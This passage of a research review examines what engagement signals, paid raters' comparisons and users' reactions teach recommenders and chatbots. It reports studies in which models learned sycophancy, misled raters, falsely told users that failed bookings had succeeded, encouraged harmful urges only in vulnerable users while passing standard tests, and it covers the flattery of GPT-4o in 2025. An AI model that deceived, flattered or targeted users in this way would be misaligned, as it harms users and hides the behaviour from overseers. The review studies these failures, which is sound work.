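Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new timeline also had fewer tweets from the other side.

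This complicates a popular explanation of what is wrong with ranking by engagement. Amanda Agan, Diag Davenport, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan argue in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that algorithms trained on people's quick, automatic behaviour learn biases that people would correct if they stopped to think. They found that ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to members of their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. On Twitter, with groups defined by politics, the result was the opposite. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

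If so, asking people would give them a feed closer to what they want, but not necessarily a better one. A hedonist might be content with the third timeline, since it made readers happier and less angry. An objective list theorist who thinks that understanding other people is part of a good life would hesitate. It may be possible to avoid this conflict. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the other side, the timeline had much less such hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side.

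The third timeline used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would mostly have to predict them, and the workshop's typical correlation of 0.2 makes that sound hopeless. But a weak prediction is worth more when there are more posts to choose from. If answers and predictions both follow bell curves, then

Average gain in preference = correlation × how far above average the chosen predictions are

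With a correlation of 0.2, choosing the half of a large set of posts with the highest predictions, which average about 0.8 SD above the mean, gives a gain of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 SD. Bekavac and Mayer report that X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the feed. The ten highest predictions would average about 2.8 SD above the mean, for a gain of 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 SD. This estimate is optimistic because predictions may be least reliable for the most extreme posts, and ranking only by predicted answers would probably lose some engagement. Even so, a low correlation is a weak reason to ignore surveys.

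### Experiments that changed the feed

To learn how a month of seeing a certain kind of tweet affects people, researchers have to change what people see and then wait, because a person's opinion of one such tweet doesn't measure that effect.

Before the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, the time these users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The researchers detected no change in political attitudes or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization either.

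This comparison doesn't fairly test engagement against something better, because a chronological feed isn't designed to serve anybody's welfare. The ordinary feed also ranked posts partly on quality, which the chronological feed largely didn't. When researchers switched the ranking off, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did measure well-being. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and had no significant effect on well-being. This is what we would expect if the extra engagement were worth nothing to users. But this comparison included only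 about 1,200 people, too few to reliably detect a change in well-being much smaller than 0.16 SD, and most effects of ranking seem to be smaller than that.

The same experiment casts some doubt on chronological feeds as a baseline. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 SD on a combined index, but switching it off did not move them back. This is probably because people on the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them afterwards. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it can preserve the influence of an algorithm they no longer use. The same may be true of the newest tweets in the audit by Milli and colleagues.

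Other researchers have tried ranking posts by something other than engagement or date. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports an experiment with 1,256 people on X. For a week before the 2024 election, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Moving these posts down reduced polarization by about two points on a 100-point scale.

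In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, which lasted six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people either to the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives. The first promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

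On average the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that a feed ranked by predicted engagement may not even maximise the time people spend on it. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so some of the extra time on X could have come from people's phones.

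The participants rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse than the control group did, by 0.038 SD across four questions, and their well-being did not detectably change. Most of the decline came from two feeds, one with added news (0.068 SD) and one with challenges to stereotypes (0.064 SD). The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without making people's experience significantly worse.

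That fits what Milli and colleagues found when they asked people what they wanted. Feeds based on users' answers showed them less from political opponents, and users in this experiment who were shown more of it liked their feeds a little less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about political opponents may be "a downer", or that the feeds suffered because they hadn't been repeatedly tested on users first. Either way, a feed can be better for society than one that maximises engagement and still not benefit the person reading it. None of the five alternatives aimed at users' own welfare, so the experiment doesn't show how a feed that did would perform.

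Several of the researchers are now building open-source recommenders that people on Bluesky, a smaller social network, will be able to choose between or adapt. A choice between whole feeds is as easy to log as a click, but people can make it when they aren't scrolling, so it might be a better guide to their considered preferences if enough of them choose. On Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed.

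## What do paid raters' comparisons measure?

Recommenders learn mostly from what their users do, but chatbot developers also pay people to say which of two answers is better. Suppose Imran, a paid rater, sees two replies to Ruth's question about her sister. Reply A tells her she has every right to be furious and offers to draft a message. Reply B sympathises, then asks whether her sister gave a reason for cancelling. Imran reads both, checks the guideline and picks one within a few minutes. He doesn't know Ruth and will never hear what happened after she read the reply.

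OpenAI told raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as Coyne (2026) reports in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes stricter guidelines, used in an audit of a model. Raters saw a reference answer, put correctness first, and considered length, fluency and politeness only to break ties. This method works for questions with a known answer, but nobody could write a reference answer about Ruth's sister.

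### From choices to scores

The standard formula for predicting raters' choices from two answers' scores is called the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Turned round, it gives the difference in scores from the share of raters who prefer each answer:

Score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If 75 raters out of 100 prefer reply A to reply B, A scores ln 3, or 1.10, more than B. If 60 out of 100 prefer B to a third reply, C, then B scores ln 1.5, or 0.41, more than C. The model therefore scores A 1.50 above C and predicts that about 82 raters in 100 would choose A over C, although nobody has compared those two replies.

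Developers can't afford a hundred raters for every pair, so they fit the reward model to many different pairs at once. The penalty for each pair is −ln(the probability the model gave to the rater's choice), which is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%. Training reduces the total penalty, and the model learns from similar pairs how raters would probably split on a new one.

The scores measure how reliably raters choose an answer, not how much good it does. If 99 raters in 100 prefer the tidier of two layouts, the tidier one scores 4.6 higher. Suppose one of two replies would have kept Ruth and her sister on speaking terms, but only 60 raters in 100 see that it is better. That reply scores 0.41 higher than the other, so the reward model gives the tidier layout an advantage about eleven times as large.

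### Whose preference is it?

Imran is judging the replies on Ruth's behalf, following instructions that somebody else wrote. He earns the same whichever reply he picks and won't use either one himself, whereas the shopper in Samuelson's theory pays for her bread and apples and takes them home.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They might provide evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they might represent the public, with authority to decide how the system should behave. The InstructGPT researchers had the first role in mind. They wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they selected raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's researchers did something closer to the second in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret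 "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. OpenAI would learn from Imran's choice what its researchers probably wanted, and Anthropic would learn what Imran thinks is helpful, but neither would learn what he wants for himself.

Some rating tasks come closer to an ordinary choice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crowdworkers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful answer "as if they had written the requests". On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, unpaid users put their own questions to two models and vote on the answers. But even these users have usually read both answers before they vote, so choosing one doesn't mean giving up the other.

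For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models about subjects the participants chose and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They call these ratings "contextual preferences" and deliberately avoid the term "revealed preference", because economists use it for a set of assumptions that let them infer preferences from choices. Nobody has shown that those assumptions hold for slider ratings.

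The ratings did not simply reflect participants' stated preferences either. Before the conversations, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity. These answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model, although Kirk and colleagues think the task's design may partly explain this.

Paid ratings therefore fit poorly with the claim that easily recorded signals favour revealed preference. Imran says what he thinks when asked, so his comparison is closer to a stated preference than to a click, though it concerns someone else's good. Paying him also costs more than logging clicks. Developers had a reason to pay him that has little to do with ease. As Manning's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains, nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so comparisons serve as "the proxy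 signal".

Still, comparisons are easier to collect than news of how Ruth and her sister are getting on in the spring. A narrower version of the claim could still be true, in which ease of measurement favours answers that look good on a first reading over answers that turn out well. Whether it is true depends on what raters reward.

### What raters reward

Early studies found problems with raters' judgments. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Training on such preferences could teach a model sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil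 Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that raters noticed fewer factual errors when an answer sounded assertive, and that they gave accuracy too little weight in their overall scores.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained on judgements like these. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model convinced people more often but was no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

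These results suggest that raters like flattery and polish, so models learn to provide them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta have since found weaker support for the idea that raters like flattery. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

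| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Much of this agreement was deserved. It is sensible to reward agreement with valid factual claims, for which the difference in HH-RLHF was 14.5 percentage points. Agreement is more worrying when users make invalid claims about morality or relationships, which might include Ruth's claim that she was right to be furious. For those claims, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, it was −2.3 points, so its raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

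The unpaid users of Chatbot Arena rewarded misplaced agreement about relationships much more than the crowdworkers did. Human feedback thus favours flattery more in some datasets than in others, but payment may not be the reason, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven datasets for any feature that made an answer more likely to win, without deciding in advance what to look for. They held length constant, since people often favour longer answers. In HH-RLHF, an answer was 7 percentage points more likely to win if it gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question, and 14 points less likely if it expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. A rater with those tastes would probably choose reply A, because reply B asks Ruth about her sister's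 reason before advising her.

Other preferences are easy to misread. Answers in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant. A developer who combines Chatbot Arena with HH-RLHF also trains on conflicting preferences, because flippant jokes help an answer in the first dataset and hurt it in the second.

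### How training amplifies a slight lean

A small preference for agreement in the data can still have a large effect on a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They consider questions in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They assume that training finds the best possible trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The number β measures how hard training pushes for reward. If p is the starting model's chance of agreeing, then

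Change in the chance of agreeing = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Training makes the chatbot more sycophantic on a question exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher over the starting model's agreeing answers than over its correcting answers. Here β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers. When β is small, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

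Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot that her chain slips because it needs oil, when it is actually worn out. The starting model agrees with her 20% of the time. When raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects her, 55% choose the one that agrees, which is roughly the overall lean in HH-RLHF if we split ties evenly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers then score ln(55/45), or 0.20, more than correcting ones. With β at 1 and the score of a correction set to 0, M₁ is 1.222, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.044. The chance of agreeing rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.222 / 1.044, or about 0.03. The table shows how the result changes as β grows, and what it would be if 55% of raters preferred the correction instead.

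| β | Chance of agreeing if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Chance of agreeing if 55% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |

Training that turns a slight lean towards agreement into a habit would nearly eliminate sycophancy if the lean were against agreement. The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with Ruth. If it had done so only 1% of the time, the first column would end at 7%.

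A few unusual answers can reverse the result under strong training. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten is exceptionally charming and scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5, so a developer who compared only average rewards would predict that training makes agreeing less likely. With β at 0.1, the chance of agreeing does fall, from 20% to 19%. With β at 1, it rises from 20% to 59%, because the charming answers dominate M₁.

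Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is. They added a false belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Having more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased it on the others. The questions had known answers, so the percentages may not apply to advice about families.

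The paper also derives the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty subtracted from the reward for agreeing answers. In the oil example, the penalty would be 0.20, exactly cancelling the raters' preference for agreement. To apply it, a developer has to know that the user is wrong. A mechanic could establish that the user is wrong about the chain, but nobody at the company knows whether Ruth was right about her sister.

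### Mistakes, timing and the wrong question

Critics of rating data often treat three separate faults as one: raters make mistakes, they judge before anyone knows the consequences, and they may be answering the wrong question.

Mistakes are common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated their comparisons three days later preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their choices, and that reward models absorbed the resulting errors with no visible change in the usual metrics.

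Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a PRISM participant who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That case was extreme, but when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale about 20% of the time.

Careless mistakes make the data weaker without favouring any particular idea of what is good for people. If 90% of attentive raters prefer an answer but 30% of all ratings are random, the answer still wins, but its share falls to 78% and its lead in score shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.3. Systematic mistakes are worse, because collecting more ratings doesn't remove them. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters judged requests less harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Leaving out the most inconsistent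 raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. But a developer could reduce mistakes like these with better raters or more time and still be training on the same idea of a good answer.

Better raters would face the same timing problem. Even if Imran were wise, careful and unhurried, he would have to guess whether reply A will lead to a quarrel that lasts until spring. The people in Wen's experiment could in principle have found the errors by checking the text or running the program, but the facts that would settle Ruth's case don't exist yet. Early judgement therefore pushes training towards advice that is appealing when it arrives. Researchers can test this directly by collecting feedback after the consequences are known. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues did so with simulated consequences in *RLHS* (2025) and found that it changed how chatbots behaved.

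What raters are asked matters separately from when they judge, because even an early judgement can be about the right thing. Asked "Which reply is better?", Imran has to decide what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so a check for carelessness wouldn't reveal the difference.

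*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording the question changes what a system learns. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle crossing a grid, where collecting a coin earns 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second said which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third said which reflected better decision-making. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal does well on immediate outcomes but badly on decision-making.

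Both new wordings moved people's choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small and only the effect for immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Rewards learned from the reworded questions also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from the plain question. Each group had only nine people and the task was a simple game, but the experiment changed only the wording.

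Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people like Imran. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed an AI judge to either emphasise or play down values such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small language model on its scores. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

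Chatbot Arena's users tend to vote against a model that refuses a harmful request. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of those votes. The accuracy of a reward model trained on the votes rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a set of safety comparisons, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer.

None of these experiments asked raters which reply would leave the user better off. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) proposes a different change, replacing "which is better?" with "what is wrong?". Cheng argues that errors are easier to identify and verify than merits, but offers no new experiments. The idea might help with Ruth's mistake about the oil, but reply A contains no false statement for Imran to point out.

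Asking Imran which reply would be better for Ruth in six months would take no longer than asking which he prefers. So the cost of collecting answers can't explain why developers don't ask him for that prediction, though it can explain why they don't wait to see what happens to her. They may not ask because his answers would be hard to check. According to Coyne, developers commonly validate ratings by comparing them with the designers' own labels or with other raters' answers. Raters probably agree more about tone and layout than about how a stranger's next six months will go, so a developer who kept only the questions that produced high agreement would tend to drop the one about Ruth's future.

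## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' reactions?

Imran had to guess what would help Ruth, but Ruth can react to the chatbot's answers herself, and collecting her reactions costs the developer almost nothing. A company that already stores conversations can learn from a thumbs up, a heart, or whether somebody sent another message, without hiring raters or writing guidelines for them. OpenAI and Meta have described what happened when they trained on such reactions, and Anthropic has studied what its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would reward. Two earlier experiments gave some idea of what to expect.

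### Longer conversations and simulated users

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. They thought paying people to rank responses would be too slow and expensive, so they labelled the bots' messages automatically. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied to it, so the last message in a conversation counted as a failure. For each reply, the bot wrote four candidates, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

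Conversations became up to 70% longer, but the company mainly wanted to improve retention. Irvine and colleagues call retention a "challenging and expensive" metric because measuring it requires keeping new users on the same chatbot for a month. They therefore compared most reward models by conversation length, usually over twelve hours, and saved the month-long test for the best ones. The developers say outright that they used a proxy because it was easier to measure, although retention is also only a record of behaviour.

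Length was an unreliable proxy even for retention. The table shows how three reward models changed each measure in a thirty-day test, compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Training a model to avoid requests for a different response, which are a mild form of complaint, brought back more users than training it to keep them talking. Nobody asked the returning users whether they were glad they had spent their time this way.

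In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's feedback would have been costly and perhaps unethical, so they used language models to simulate the users. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds of training, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, encouraging them to act on harmful urges, and agreeing with extreme political opinions.

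In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from hints in the information it had about them, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This could please all the users, whereas encouraging everyone's bad habits would have annoyed the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

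The researchers also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of booking, which is harder to notice.

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers designed them to, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would. But it does show that a developer who looks only at averages could miss serious harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. With a user such as Ruth, it can draw on the whole conversation, and perhaps on a memory of earlier ones.

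### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, based on things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

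For example, suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 1 point more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering reply 3 points more. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the model learns to flatter even though the main reward has not changed.

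OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company's explanation was an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, is more definite. It reports that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

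The decision to launch is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in A/B tests the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure, and that users given this version were more likely to return daily. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

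The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI followed favourable numbers despite an unfavourable judgement.

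Measurability bias seems to explain only part of this, because sycophancy was not especially hard to measure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but had not made a sycophancy test part of its launch process. OpenAI was also competing for daily users, which gave it other reasons to like a model that brought them back.

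People liked the model in the A/B test but complained about it within days of the launch. Perhaps those who complained loudly were not typical, or perhaps flattery is pleasant in one answer but tiresome after a few days. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI came closer to the second explanation, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If that is right, users' stated preferences, in the form of complaints, exposed a problem that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to create.

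OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
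- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would change how it collected and used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

The first two might have stopped the April launch. Only the last changes what the model is trained toward, and OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, users went back to a version from March that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also considered sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen or what caused them, and the April update was available too briefly to account for most of them.

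In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and that some of them protested. Someone who thinks people are entitled to judge what is good for them could fairly object to the retirement, even if the model had been bad for some of the people who loved it.

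### Meta's hearts

The most detailed public account of training on real users' reactions is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. The researchers worked with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a message to leave a heart. They wanted a signal that was common enough to use, correlated with long-term satisfaction and easy to interpret as positive or negative.

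Ease of collection was therefore an explicit criterion, but hearts were far from the most plentiful signal available. Users leave them on only about 0.1% of messages, whereas Meta can see after every message whether the user kept talking. Meta gave up a lot of data for a signal with a clearer meaning. This counts against the simplest version of measurability bias, in which developers use whatever signal they have most of.

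Han and colleagues checked the link with long-term satisfaction over only two weeks, by looking at whether new users were still active in the second. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs up with 5% higher odds. If half of users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would mean about 52% did. People who are enthusiastic about chatbots may both leave more hearts and stay longer, so these figures don't show that earning a heart makes anyone stay.

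The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. The researchers warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model. A developer may therefore favour a quick reaction because it is easy both to collect and to predict.

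They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. The A/B test covered at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
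| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages, or about one for every 3,600 messages. Each may stand for several users who were pleased but didn't press anything, though Meta did not measure that. The gain with a weight of 0.1 is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

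The fall in helpfulness is also hard to interpret. It is real, but the 16% figure for the higher weight makes it look larger than it is. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons, and such scores have no natural zero, so a percentage change in one means little. At the higher weight, the average fell from 1.53 to 1.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would choose the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. At the lower weight, they would choose it about 52% of the time.

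When trained on heart reactions, the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. People often leave a heart as they finish a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts more weight could say goodbye over and over when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions as the original did.

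At Chai, by contrast, rewarding the chatbot for keeping users talking made conversations longer. Both companies wanted people to enjoy the chatbot and come back, but the other company's signal favoured ending the conversation. The difference came from when people happen to use a button, which has little to do with what is good for them.

Among the most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The main change the researchers noticed was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Their reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Ruth might have welcomed some warmth after a miserable day, and a hedonist would count that as a benefit. But a system that rewards warmth and can't recognise a mistake would not be much help in working out whether her sister had a good reason to cancel. Han and colleagues describe hearts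 as practical proxies and don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They did not ask users about satisfaction or well-being.

### What Claude's users approved of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at which conversations would be rewarded if a chatbot were trained on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though they did not train one themselves. They used more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs up.

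The researchers used a language model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In such conversations, Claude might agree that a user's colleagues were conspiring against him, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a complete message for a user to send to an ex. Ruth's conversation included mild versions of the last two. The researchers measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what happened next.

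Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got more thumbs up than average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people prefer talking about relationships to debugging code. The share of thumbs up was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, or when they seemed to have adopted a value judgement that wasn't really theirs. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation more favourably than average, perhaps because they didn't know the belief was false.

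Regretted actions got low ratings partly because of how the researchers identified them. Among other signs, they looked for statements like "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a user who has just typed that is unlikely to press thumbs up. Still, the finding shows that thumbs ratings can reflect a bad outcome if the user comes back and reports it.

Few users tell Claude that they regret following its advice. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, only 0.018% showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Yet about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Many people may have followed the advice and been happy with it. Others will have regretted it without telling Claude or going back to change their rating, so their regret would be missing from the data used to train a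 reward model.

Sharma and colleagues also report a contrasting result from a standard preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting responses from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best one from larger and larger sets of those answers. As the sets grew, the share of distorting answers among those selected neither rose nor fell substantially. The preference model therefore neither amplified nor discouraged the distortion that users' thumbs ratings seemed to favour.

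One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a bad response. A tired user who has a report due and has not eaten all day asks Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model favoured an answer that told the user to stop and eat immediately. The alternative gave nearly the same advice, but left the decision to the user and asked what sounded more doable. The researchers' grader classed the first answer as disempowering, but plenty of hungry people would prefer it and come to no harm. The researchers also found that the grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason.

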